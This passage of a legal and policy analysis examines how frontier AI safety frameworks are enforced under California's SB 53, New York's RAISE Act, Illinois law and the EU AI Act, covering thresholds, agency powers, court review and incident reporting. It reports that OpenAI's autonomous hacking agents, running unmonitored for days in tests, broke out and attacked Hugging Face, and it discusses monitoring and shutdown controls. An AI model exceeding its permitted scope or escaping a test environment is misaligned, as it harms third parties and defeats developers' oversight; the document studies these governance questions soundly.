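The state's case would rest mainly on OpenAI's own publications. The company had rated the model High and used it widely, and its monitoring fell short of the standard for internal deployment. Outsiders had also adopted the stricter reading of the clause long before a lawsuit gave anyone a reason to favor it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

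The state could also argue that a company should bear the consequences of its own unclear drafting. Courts often read an ambiguous insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it. Similarly, the Federal Trade Commission holds a seller responsible if reasonable consumers could read an advertising claim in two ways and one of them is false. The public relies on a framework in much the same way, even though it is neither a contract nor an advertisement. SB 53 also requires courts to interpret it liberally, although that requirement does not strictly apply to a document that OpenAI wrote.

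OpenAI could reasonably appeal to the purpose of the clause. A model that cannot work alone for long is unlikely to carry out a campaign of sabotage, so the company may have seen no reason to guard against one. Judges are also reluctant to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI had rated the model High only as a precaution. If caution about one threshold exposes a company to penalties under another clause, its lawyers may advise it to be less cautious next time.

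Under the Midas Project's reading, a judge could decide whether the trigger was met by looking up the model's rating. Under OpenAI's, the state would also have to prove that the model had long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI said it had no robust test or threshold. The system card contains evidence both for and against such autonomy. US government testers found that the model was still making progress on hard hacking problems after tens of hours, but it solved none of the challenges in an outside test of long, multi-stage attacks.

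OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that capability out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it lacked evidence that the model had it. There may be good reasons for the difference, but a company that writes its own framework can decide, for each threshold, whether inconclusive tests count as crossing it.

The Midas Project probably has the better argument about the wording, since OpenAI conceded that its framework could give that impression. A court is less certain to impose a penalty. OpenAI would also have to argue that its explanation only clarified the framework. If the explanation materially modified it, the Act required OpenAI to publish the modified framework within 30 days, and a note in a system card would probably not be enough. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling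 has followed.

### The promise to halt development at "Critical"

In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the argument turned to a more demanding promise, about when the company would stop development. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (Nolan, 2026), the Preparedness Framework describes two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

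Calvin thought the unreleased model in the attack had met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that, if it had not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston also thought the models met the definition on a plain reading, but he said OpenAI could disagree because the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels". The attack may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system. An OpenAI spokesperson did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said the company was reviewing the incident.

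The attack also weakened OpenAI's position on the February clause. The agents had worked independently for days, which seemed to satisfy the autonomy condition, and Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could argue that testing a model's hacking ability is not "large-scale internal deployment", although about 1,200 agents were running. SB 53 does not settle this, because it defines "deploy" as making a model available to somebody outside the company.

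By then it was also less clear that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies "relevant parts" of the older policy to legal obligations. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law. To enforce the promise to halt, the state would therefore have to show either that the promise was part of the new framework or that the Preparedness Framework still counted under the Act. The Act gives the second argument some support because it defines a frontier AI framework by its contents (documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks), not by its name. OpenAI could reply that the Act requires one framework and that it has published one.

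Weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had not made a final classification but paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a broader slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. All use of Astra with tools now required monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models. Some training and testing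 of Astra continued under the new rules.

OpenAI took these substantial precautions without a court order, but it is less clear whether they amounted to halting "further development". If being unable to rule out the capability was enough to trigger the promise, as it had been for the High rating in February, the continued training looks like a breach. If the trigger was a final classification, OpenAI could keep training until it made one, and it did not determine that a version of Astra had reached Critical until November. The promise also lasted only until OpenAI had "specified" suitable safeguards. Taken literally, this let the company end the halt by writing a standard before it had built anything that met it.

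On 18 November OpenAI published a set of safeguards for research, internal use and release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could check the 35-second limit with a stopwatch, so it is far easier to enforce than a promise to halt "further development".

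State officials have so far relied mostly on other laws. In a 4 August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), a group of states complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its testing environment was actually isolated. California served a subpoena in October and sued on 16 November. The suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and the company replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A judge could therefore rule on whether OpenAI misled the public without deciding what "Critical" means.

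### One document for the law and another for the public

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the Act and other regulations. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks good practice should be. Anthropic argued that the Act would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices when models became more capable or competition intensified.

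Two months later the company openly abandoned a central commitment in the voluntary policy, that Anthropic would not train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates plans that the company expects to carry out on its own from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. The company will grade itself on its public goals for improving safeguards, which it says are not hard commitments.

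The policy still includes some promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. Outsiders would have trouble enforcing either promise, because both depend on what Anthropic knows and believes about other companies' unreleased models.

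Anthropic justified the change by arguing that one company cannot control the total risk. If a careful developer stops while others continue, it argued, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the most capable models. This argument is serious, but any competitor could use it to justify continuing. Anthropic also cited ambiguous test results, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards it might be unable to build alone. It considered making its higher safety levels easy to meet by definition, but rejected the idea because that would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

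None of these reasons is fear of a penalty, and little evidence suggests that SB 53 caused the revision, but the Act did influence how Anthropic drafted the policy. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with California's definition in separate documents. This makes it harder to argue that the voluntary policy is the framework the Act requires the company to follow.

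One reason to let companies keep two documents is that a company that might owe a penalty for missing any published goal would probably publish fewer and easier goals. But the state may then be unable to enforce the document that journalists and employees know best. The Act partly addresses this by banning misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. The ban would cover a false claim that a safeguard was working, but probably not an honest announcement that the company no longer promised to have one.

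### Who ends up defining compliance

There are good reasons to let developers write the first draft of the thresholds, because they know what their models can do and which tests have stopped being informative. OpenAI changed its hacking tests in five releases between April 2025 and February 2026, and a legislature could not have kept up. Within a month of disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had also begun to apply new rules on isolation and monitoring. A company that first had to ask an agency to amend a regulation might have spent that month on the request.

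Developers that can change their rules quickly can also weaken them quickly. In May 2025, shortly before applying its stricter security standard for the first time, Anthropic revised the standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company explained that the dangers it was guarding against at that level did not depend much on a few employees stealing a model. That may well be right, but a company that expected to miss its own standard could make the same kind of change, and SB 53 would only require it to publish its reasons.

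Legal liability gives companies another reason to be vague, since a vague commitment is harder to violate. OpenAI can stop a model within 35 seconds, and it said in August that it "aims" to issue alerts within 30 minutes. If both appeared in a binding framework, a stop that took 40 seconds would be a violation, but an alert that took 40 minutes might not be, because OpenAI would have committed only to aim for 30.

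Liability does not explain all the vagueness, however. In October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped a rule that testers should use 1 per cent of a model's training compute to bring out its abilities. It replaced the figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from attackers, because specific methods might go out of date. An engineer could therefore have sound technical reasons for wanting a looser promise, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether a promise was loosened for technical or legal reasons.

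The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies give meaning to unclear laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without saying in detail what employers had to do. Personnel departments responded with anti-discrimination policies, training and grievance procedures, which spread until managers and lawyers saw them as the way to comply. Edelman and her colleagues then examined federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly treated having such procedures as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. She called this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to regulate help determine its content.

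Frontier AI law may be further along this path than employment law was, because the legislature deliberately adopted the companies' practice. According to SB 53's opening findings, major developers had already established safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic counts the laws in California, New York and Europe among the successes of its own policy, and says the policy's principles helped inform them. SB 53 also requires each company to describe in its framework how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so the companies' shared practice becomes a standard by which the public judges each of them.

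Edelman's theory implies that a court may come to accept a procedure as a substitute for the result, even though some employers surely treated people better because of their procedures. Judges can resist this in negligence cases. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for failing to carry radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugboats had them. The court reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. A judge applying SB 53's framework duty cannot easily do the same, because if every developer's framework omits an obvious precaution, none of them has broken its own rules.

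### Drafting rules for the companies' drafts

A legislature can limit these problems without writing the thresholds itself. Most importantly, it could specify minimum content, as the EU's code does. A company would have to state what each threshold measures, which result counts as crossing it, what the company will then do and by when, and what happens if the tests are inconclusive.

OpenAI could have kept its autonomy condition under such a rule. An invented version of the clause might read: "Before a model rated High in cybersecurity performs more than 1,000 internal tasks a day, we will monitor it with a system that can stop it in real time. This does not apply if the model completes fewer than one in ten of the eight-hour tasks in our published test." A judge could apply this clause by checking the model's rating, usage log and test score. Anyone who thought one in ten was too high could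 object before the release.

If the statute named the tests, every company would have to use the same ones, which would make frameworks comparable and prevent a developer from choosing a test that suited its model. But tests quickly become outdated as models improve, as OpenAI's repeated revisions show. A statute could instead require each company to name its tests in advance and keep reporting results from the old tests for some time after it switches to new ones.

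The law could deal with convenient amendments by requiring advance notice. A company could strengthen its framework at once but would have to publish any weakening 30 days before relying on it, and could not apply the weaker version to a model it had already begun to test. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic already promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, earlier than SB 53 requires. Companies would dispute what counts as weakening; OpenAI, for example, would no doubt have called its February explanation a clarification. The delay could also do harm if a rule turned out to be counterproductive, so the law would need an exception for emergencies.

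The law could also direct courts to read ambiguous promises against the company that wrote them. OpenAI would then have had a strong reason to correct its wording before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. On its own, this rule would encourage companies to delete any promise they could not word perfectly, so the law would also need to require minimum content that they cannot delete. Legislators should also protect precautionary ratings, for example by reducing the penalty for a company that treated a model as having reached a threshold before it had proof and explained publicly which safeguards were not yet ready.

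Finally, the law could require each company to identify which document is its legal framework and list any safety promises it has made elsewhere but left out of that document. This would let readers see, before the next incident, whether the state could enforce a promise to halt development, though it would not turn voluntary goals into duties.

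## Giving agencies the power to interpret and update the rules

A developer can rewrite its own framework in a week, but a legislature needs months to amend a statute, even when it hurries. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, partly to postpone rules that companies were not ready to follow. The Parliament and the Council adopted the amendments in June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus*, and the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July. That was fast for European legislation, but over a slightly longer period OpenAI changed its hacking tests about every two months.

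Legislatures often set the aim of a law and let an agency supply the technical content. The agency can hire specialists and revise one number without reopening the whole statute. Legislators also delegate when they cannot agree, because "appropriate safeguards" is easier to vote for than a list of safeguards. But delegation lets unelected officials decide how much danger the public should accept, and it leaves companies unsure how long a rule will last.

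### What each law hands over

The Commission has the widest powers. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, it "shall" amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks, designate individual models and approve codes of practice. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) suggests that it might add further thresholds. Legislators kept some control over these amendments. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 97*, the power to amend the threshold lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke it at any time.

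New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the RAISE Act. The office may also consider new reporting duties, such as information that developers must supply after an incident, according to the text from the New York State Senate. It cannot raise the compute threshold, because the statute sets it at 10²⁶ operations. But it could probably decide how to count those operations, such as whether to include the ones in a failed training run.

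New York's courts would also limit how far the office could go. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down restrictions on indoor smoking because a health council had weighed public health against business interests on its own, after legislators had repeatedly failed to agree. Courts would probably uphold a rule requiring more detail after an incident, since the RAISE Act mentions that possibility, but they would probably strike down a rule forbidding the release of certain models.

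California gave its agencies much less power. The Department of Technology may only recommend changes, and only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". AGORA's copy of the act does not list "critical safety incident" among them, so the department has no duty to review the definition that officials applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The Office of Emergency Services can make regulations only on whether a federal reporting rule is strict enough to replace California's. In Illinois, according to the General Assembly's text, the bill as engrossed gives the emergency management agency no general rulemaking power, and the agency can only recommend updates.

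### Raising the compute threshold

Suppose that cheaper computing has taken dozens of ordinary models past 10²⁶ operations, so the figure no longer picks out the frontier. The first model to pass it was Grok 3, released in February 2025, according to Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Raising the figure, or the EU's lower one, would involve these steps:

| Jurisdiction | Who has to notice | Who decides | Likely timing if nothing causes a delay |
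|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Office | Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the change |
| California | Department of Technology, yearly from 1 January 2027 | Legislature and governor | January 2028 |
| New York | The new office, yearly from January 2028 | Legislature and governor | Late 2028 |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency, yearly from January 2029 | Legislature and governor | January 2030 |

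The dates for the states assume that legislators wait for the first official recommendation and pass a bill in their next session. California's SB 53 took about that long. It was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took effect a year later. Legislators could also act without waiting for a recommendation.

On paper, the European procedure is much quicker. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the new figure and notifies the Parliament and the Council. They then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three, but they cannot rewrite the proposal.

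The Commission has hesitated to change the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that in July 2025 it was planning to brief governments on a change that September. The following February, an internal note listed a review among the year's priorities, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

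A member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, since the Act uses the word "shall". But the state would have to show that an update was necessary, and the Commission has considerable freedom to judge that.

Choosing a new threshold is also political. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, while Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the classification. Letting officials correct a mistake quickly also gives companies and governments a single office to lobby. In California, they would have to persuade both houses of the legislature and the governor.

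A threshold that has become too low matters more in Europe because the AI Act has no revenue test for models with systemic risk, while the revenue test in the American states spares small companies the framework duty. The states are less able to deal with a threshold that is too high. If a company trains a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk, but officials in California or New York can only recommend a new law.

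Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track danger better than compute does, but it would give developers less warning than a compute figure that an agency had to reconsider every year.

### Codes of practice and technical standards

European law also places codes of practice between the statute and a company's own plan. The AI Office appointed independent experts to draft the code for general-purpose models, and they took comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaigners. The drafters of a later code on labelling AI-generated content also heard from rights holders and member states, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

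Signing a code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign the one for general-purpose models, as Meta did, must show in some other adequate way that it complies with the AI Act. A company that signs and then breaks a promise in the code loses its easiest proof of compliance, though the breach is not an offence in itself. The Commission could also give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but the Act does not specify what this would mean for a company that refused to sign.

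European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and regulators must presume that a company meeting a published standard complies with the requirements it covers. Companies can use this presumption only once the standards are finished. When the Commission proposed its 2025 amendments to the AI Act, it listed missing standards for high-risk AI systems among the problems that could delay key provisions. Legislators then postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to The Brussels Times.

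Standards have little direct force in the American states, because a large developer must describe how its framework incorporates them but is not required to adopt any particular one.

Critics object that the companies shape the rules meant to bind them. Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the AI Act turns uncertainty into a flexible legal category and leaves private actors to make key decisions about what systemic risk means. During the drafting of the code for general-purpose models, campaigners complained that developers had separate workshops with the experts writing it. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* notes that the resulting code does not settle the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway.

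The criticism is partly right. Drafters need the developers' help, because nobody else knows as much about which tests still work, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code was not simply what the industry wanted. But most of the leading developers did sign, and they would have been less likely to if the code had required anything they found unacceptable. The Commission's power to write common rules if the drafters failed gave companies some reason to compromise, but how much depended on whether officials could have written better rules themselves.

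### How courts review an agency's decision

A developer can ask a court to annul an agency's decision. Judges usually defer to the agency on some questions and decide others themselves, so the outcome may depend on whether the dispute is about facts or about what the statute means.

The leading American case on scientific facts is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanent storage of certain nuclear wastes would have no significant effect on the environment. Nobody had built a permanent storage site, and the agency admitted that its assumption was uncertain. But it had made pessimistic assumptions elsewhere, such as that all the radioactive gases in spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site.

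The Supreme Court upheld the rule unanimously. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential". The agency had assumed that something was safe, so the same deference would protect an AI regulator that wrongly cleared a dangerous model.

An agency must still give reasons for its decisions when courts defer to it. Later the same month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the court set aside the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts, because officials had not explained why they rejected a rule requiring airbags alone.

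In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen challenged a federal agency's rule that made them pay up to about $710 a day for the observers who monitored their catch, although the statute did not clearly give the agency that power. For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's view persuasive. Congress can also give an agency discretion explicitly, for example by telling it to require "appropriate" measures, and a court then only checks that the agency has stayed within its limits.

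EU courts similarly decide the meaning of EU law themselves but review the Commission's complex scientific assessments for "manifest error", as they did in *Pfizer*. They check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion, but do not substitute their own scientific view.

Suppose a law allows a regulator to suspend a model when a catastrophic risk is "imminent". The regulator suspends a model that succeeded in 30 of 100 attack scenarios, and the developer sues.

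| Question | American federal court | EU court |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model succeed 30 times? | Accepts the finding if the record reasonably supports it | Checks that the evidence is accurate and reliable |
| Would it succeed in real attacks? | Defers heavily if the agency explains its prediction | Looks for a manifest error |
| Does "imminent" mean within days, or within a year? | Decides for itself | Decides for itself |

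The regulator could therefore lose the case even if it won the scientific argument. If officials predicted that an attack was likely within a year, but the judge decided that "imminent" meant within days, the judge would overturn the suspension. A legislature could avoid this by defining "imminent", or by letting the regulator suspend any model that it reasonably considers too dangerous. It could also reduce the deference the regulator receives on the facts. The July version of the FRONTIER Act does this by making the Commerce Secretary justify an emergency order at a hearing.

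*Loper Bright* also gives agencies a new reason to engage in the science charade that Wagner described. An official who says "our experts find the risk imminent" may get deference for the same choice that a judge could reject if the official said "we read 'imminent' to include next year." Judges will have to separate the prediction from the definition, which is hard when the agency has combined them in one sentence.

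EU courts are restrained in reviewing scientific judgments, but they compensate by being strict about procedure. In 2025 the General Court annulled the supervision fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set out its method for counting their users in the wrong kind of legal instrument. An AI developer could try a similar argument against the Commission's guidelines on counting training compute. Those guidelines are not a delegated act, yet they determine whether a distilled model falls above or below 10²⁵ operations. A draft regulation on model evaluations and fines would let providers see the file and reply to preliminary findings, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. If the Commission skipped those steps, it could lose in court even if it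 was right about the model.

*Loper Bright* interprets the statute that governs federal agencies, so it does not bind state courts reviewing state agencies. New York's courts often defer to an agency's specialised knowledge, but not on purely statutory questions. In California, under *Yamaha Corp. v. State Board of Equalization* (1998), the weight of an agency's interpretation depends on factors such as the agency's expertise and how carefully it reached its view. The Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable. A judge would probably give that statement little weight, because it was a remark at a hearing and METR had not yet published its evidence.

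None of the three state acts lets an agency find that a model is dangerous and order it off the market. When a state attorney general sues over a frontier AI framework, the court hears the evidence itself and has no agency finding to defer to.

### Staff and expertise

Judges defer to agencies on science because they assume the agencies know more. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the European unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin. If 30 models needed supervision, the unit would have little more than one person for each.

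tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the whole AI Office has about 145 staff and suggests that supervising the strongest models would probably take more than 150. It attributes slow recruitment largely to the EU's rigid pay scales, which cannot match industry salaries. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that on 31 July the Commission was adding 38 people to the AI Office. But in October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times count of only about 40 people in the safety unit.

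The Commission can also draw on a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can help officials notice a problem and defend a finding in court, but it can't replace full-time staff who can spend weeks testing a model. Still, the AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

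The American states started later, and their acts set no staffing levels to compare. Davis Polk described New York's office as "as-yet-unnamed" in its account of the amended act. New York and Illinois do have a promising source of money, because each charges large developers for the cost of administering its act. An office of 40 specialists costing $300,000 each would need $12 million a year. Five developers splitting this equally would each pay $2.4 million, less than half a per cent of the revenue of the smallest company charged. Even with that money, a state would still be competing with Brussels and the companies for the same few experts.

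### Federal and state authority

A state can build a capable office and still lose its power to regulate, because federal law preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts in federal broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

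The order cannot repeal a state statute. Preemption has to come from the Constitution, an act of Congress or a rule that Congress authorised an agency to make. The Federal Communications Commission repealed its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic and tried to stop states from writing their own. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court struck down the blanket ban because Congress had not given the agency that power. If an agency tried to preempt state AI laws today, a court would also have to decide whether Congress had authorised it to do so, and since *Loper Bright* the court would not defer to the agency's view.

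The Justice Department could argue that the state acts burden commerce between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. The threat to funding may work better, because a governor might give up a law to keep the money, even one that a court would have upheld.

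So far the order has not stopped the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after it (Government Technology, *New York’s New AI Law Creates Oversight Office, Standards*), and Illinois followed in July 2026. In a client alert that month, the law firm Crowell & Moring concluded that California, New York and Illinois had created essentially a national framework without federal action. That framework may not stay uniform for long. If California raised its threshold to 10²⁷ operations in 2028 while Illinois kept 10²⁶ for another two years, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would be a frontier model in Illinois but not in California.

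Congress could prevent this by passing a law that preempts state rules, but none of the three major federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Even a federal law that did not mention preemption would displace state rules that conflicted with it, and judges would have to decide what counts as a conflict. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, a company could obey both that law and New York's by reporting within 72 hours. The Justice Department might still argue that Congress chose the longer period deliberately and that New York's deadline frustrated Congress's purpose.

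The states have also prepared to accept a federal standard voluntarily. California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, and a developer that opts in and then breaks the federal rule also violates state law. Illinois's engrossed text goes further and would let an equivalent federal standard replace the whole act, provided that the standard also required independent audits. Even a guidance document would qualify, so a federal agency could bring the states' rules closer together without waiting for Congress if it published a strict enough standard. California's Department of Technology must also align its recommended definitions with federal ones as far as the state act's purposes allow.

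## Collecting evidence that developers comply

A developer holds most of the evidence of whether it has performed its duties, whoever wrote them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for biological risk and to run a filter that blocks dangerous answers. A state attorney general can read the published summary of the test and try some questions on the model, as any customer could. Those checks won't show whether the testers did what the summary describes, whether they left out a worse result, or whether the filter was off for a month.

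Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that publishing more information cannot solve this problem alone, because many details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Officials therefore also depend on confidential reports, questions that developers must answer, outside inspectors and employees who speak up.

### Incident reports

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* gives a developer 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours from a reasonable belief. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had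 definitely happened, but legislators negotiated the stricter version.

A reporting deadline can depend as much on which event starts the clock as on the number of days allowed. If the Hugging Face break-in had been reportable, which California's officials decided it was not, California's deadline would have been 4 August, because OpenAI traced the break-in to its own tests on 20 July. New York's act was not in force, but its deadline would have been 23 July at the latest. A prosecutor there could have argued for 19 July if OpenAI's staff already had good reason to suspect their own agents on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. In California, the company could have replied that it had not discovered the incident until it finished tracing the attack.

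In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An ordinary report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. The developer can amend it later, so it has little excuse for waiting until it understands everything.

An incident report is good evidence that a company knew of an event by a certain date, and it commits the company to an account that investigators can check. But a company can report only what it notices, so one that monitors its models closely will have more to report than one that doesn't. OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the break-in. Nothing suggests that the company left them off to avoid a report, but a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident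 gives it no incentive to run monitors.

American health privacy rules deal with this by treating a hospital as having discovered a data breach on the day it would have known about it with reasonable diligence. An AI law could apply the same rule to developers, or directly require monitoring.

Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for AI, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the European Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

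The American acts partly make up for this by requiring large developers to send officials summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but a New York developer needs the state office's agreement to do so. Officials may learn of a danger from these summaries before anyone is hurt, but the company decides what goes into them. The public will see only anonymised annual figures on incidents, not the summaries or the incident reports. Those figures will start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

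### Information requests and official evaluations

Officials can also seek information without waiting for a report. California has relied on the Attorney General's general powers to do this, as with the subpoena served on OpenAI in October, because the state's act does not give the Office of Emergency Services power to demand documents or test a model.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and any other information needed to show compliance. The Commission must specify in its request the legal basis, the purpose, what the provider has to supply and by when, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer (Mondaq, 2026). If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do it.

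The Commission sent its first requests for information in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, three days after that report, but that seems to be when Virkkunen announced them. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, about ten developers of the most advanced models got questions on safety, and about 20 companies got questions on copyright and training data. The safety questions covered how developers secure their models, how they use outside experts to test them and how they monitor them after release. The Commission enclosed guidance on how outside testing should work.

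ECO reported that by 9 November the companies had replied on safety and the AI Office was analysing their answers. Three days earlier, the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the number of incidents, the models involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said a formal investigation was possible but did not announce one.

A question that a company is legally required to answer is useful even when the answer reveals little, because the answer can be checked later. Suppose the Commission asks how often a company's models have reached computers outside their test environment since January, and the company reports three cases. If an investigator later finds two more in the company's logs, the Commission can prove that the answer was wrong without proving that any of the five cases was dangerous. However, officials have to know what to ask, and a company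 that logged nothing can truthfully answer that it has no record.

An official evaluation produces evidence that the company did not write. Before August, the Commission could get this evidence only if companies cooperated. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model that had not led to access, while OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a model. The Commission can now require access, and it is building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Its results will have the usual limits of capability tests. They will also describe the model on the day of the test, and may reveal little about how the company was using it six months earlier.

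### Independent audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying on documents that developers write about themselves. California and New York have no such requirement, although New York's bill originally included one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

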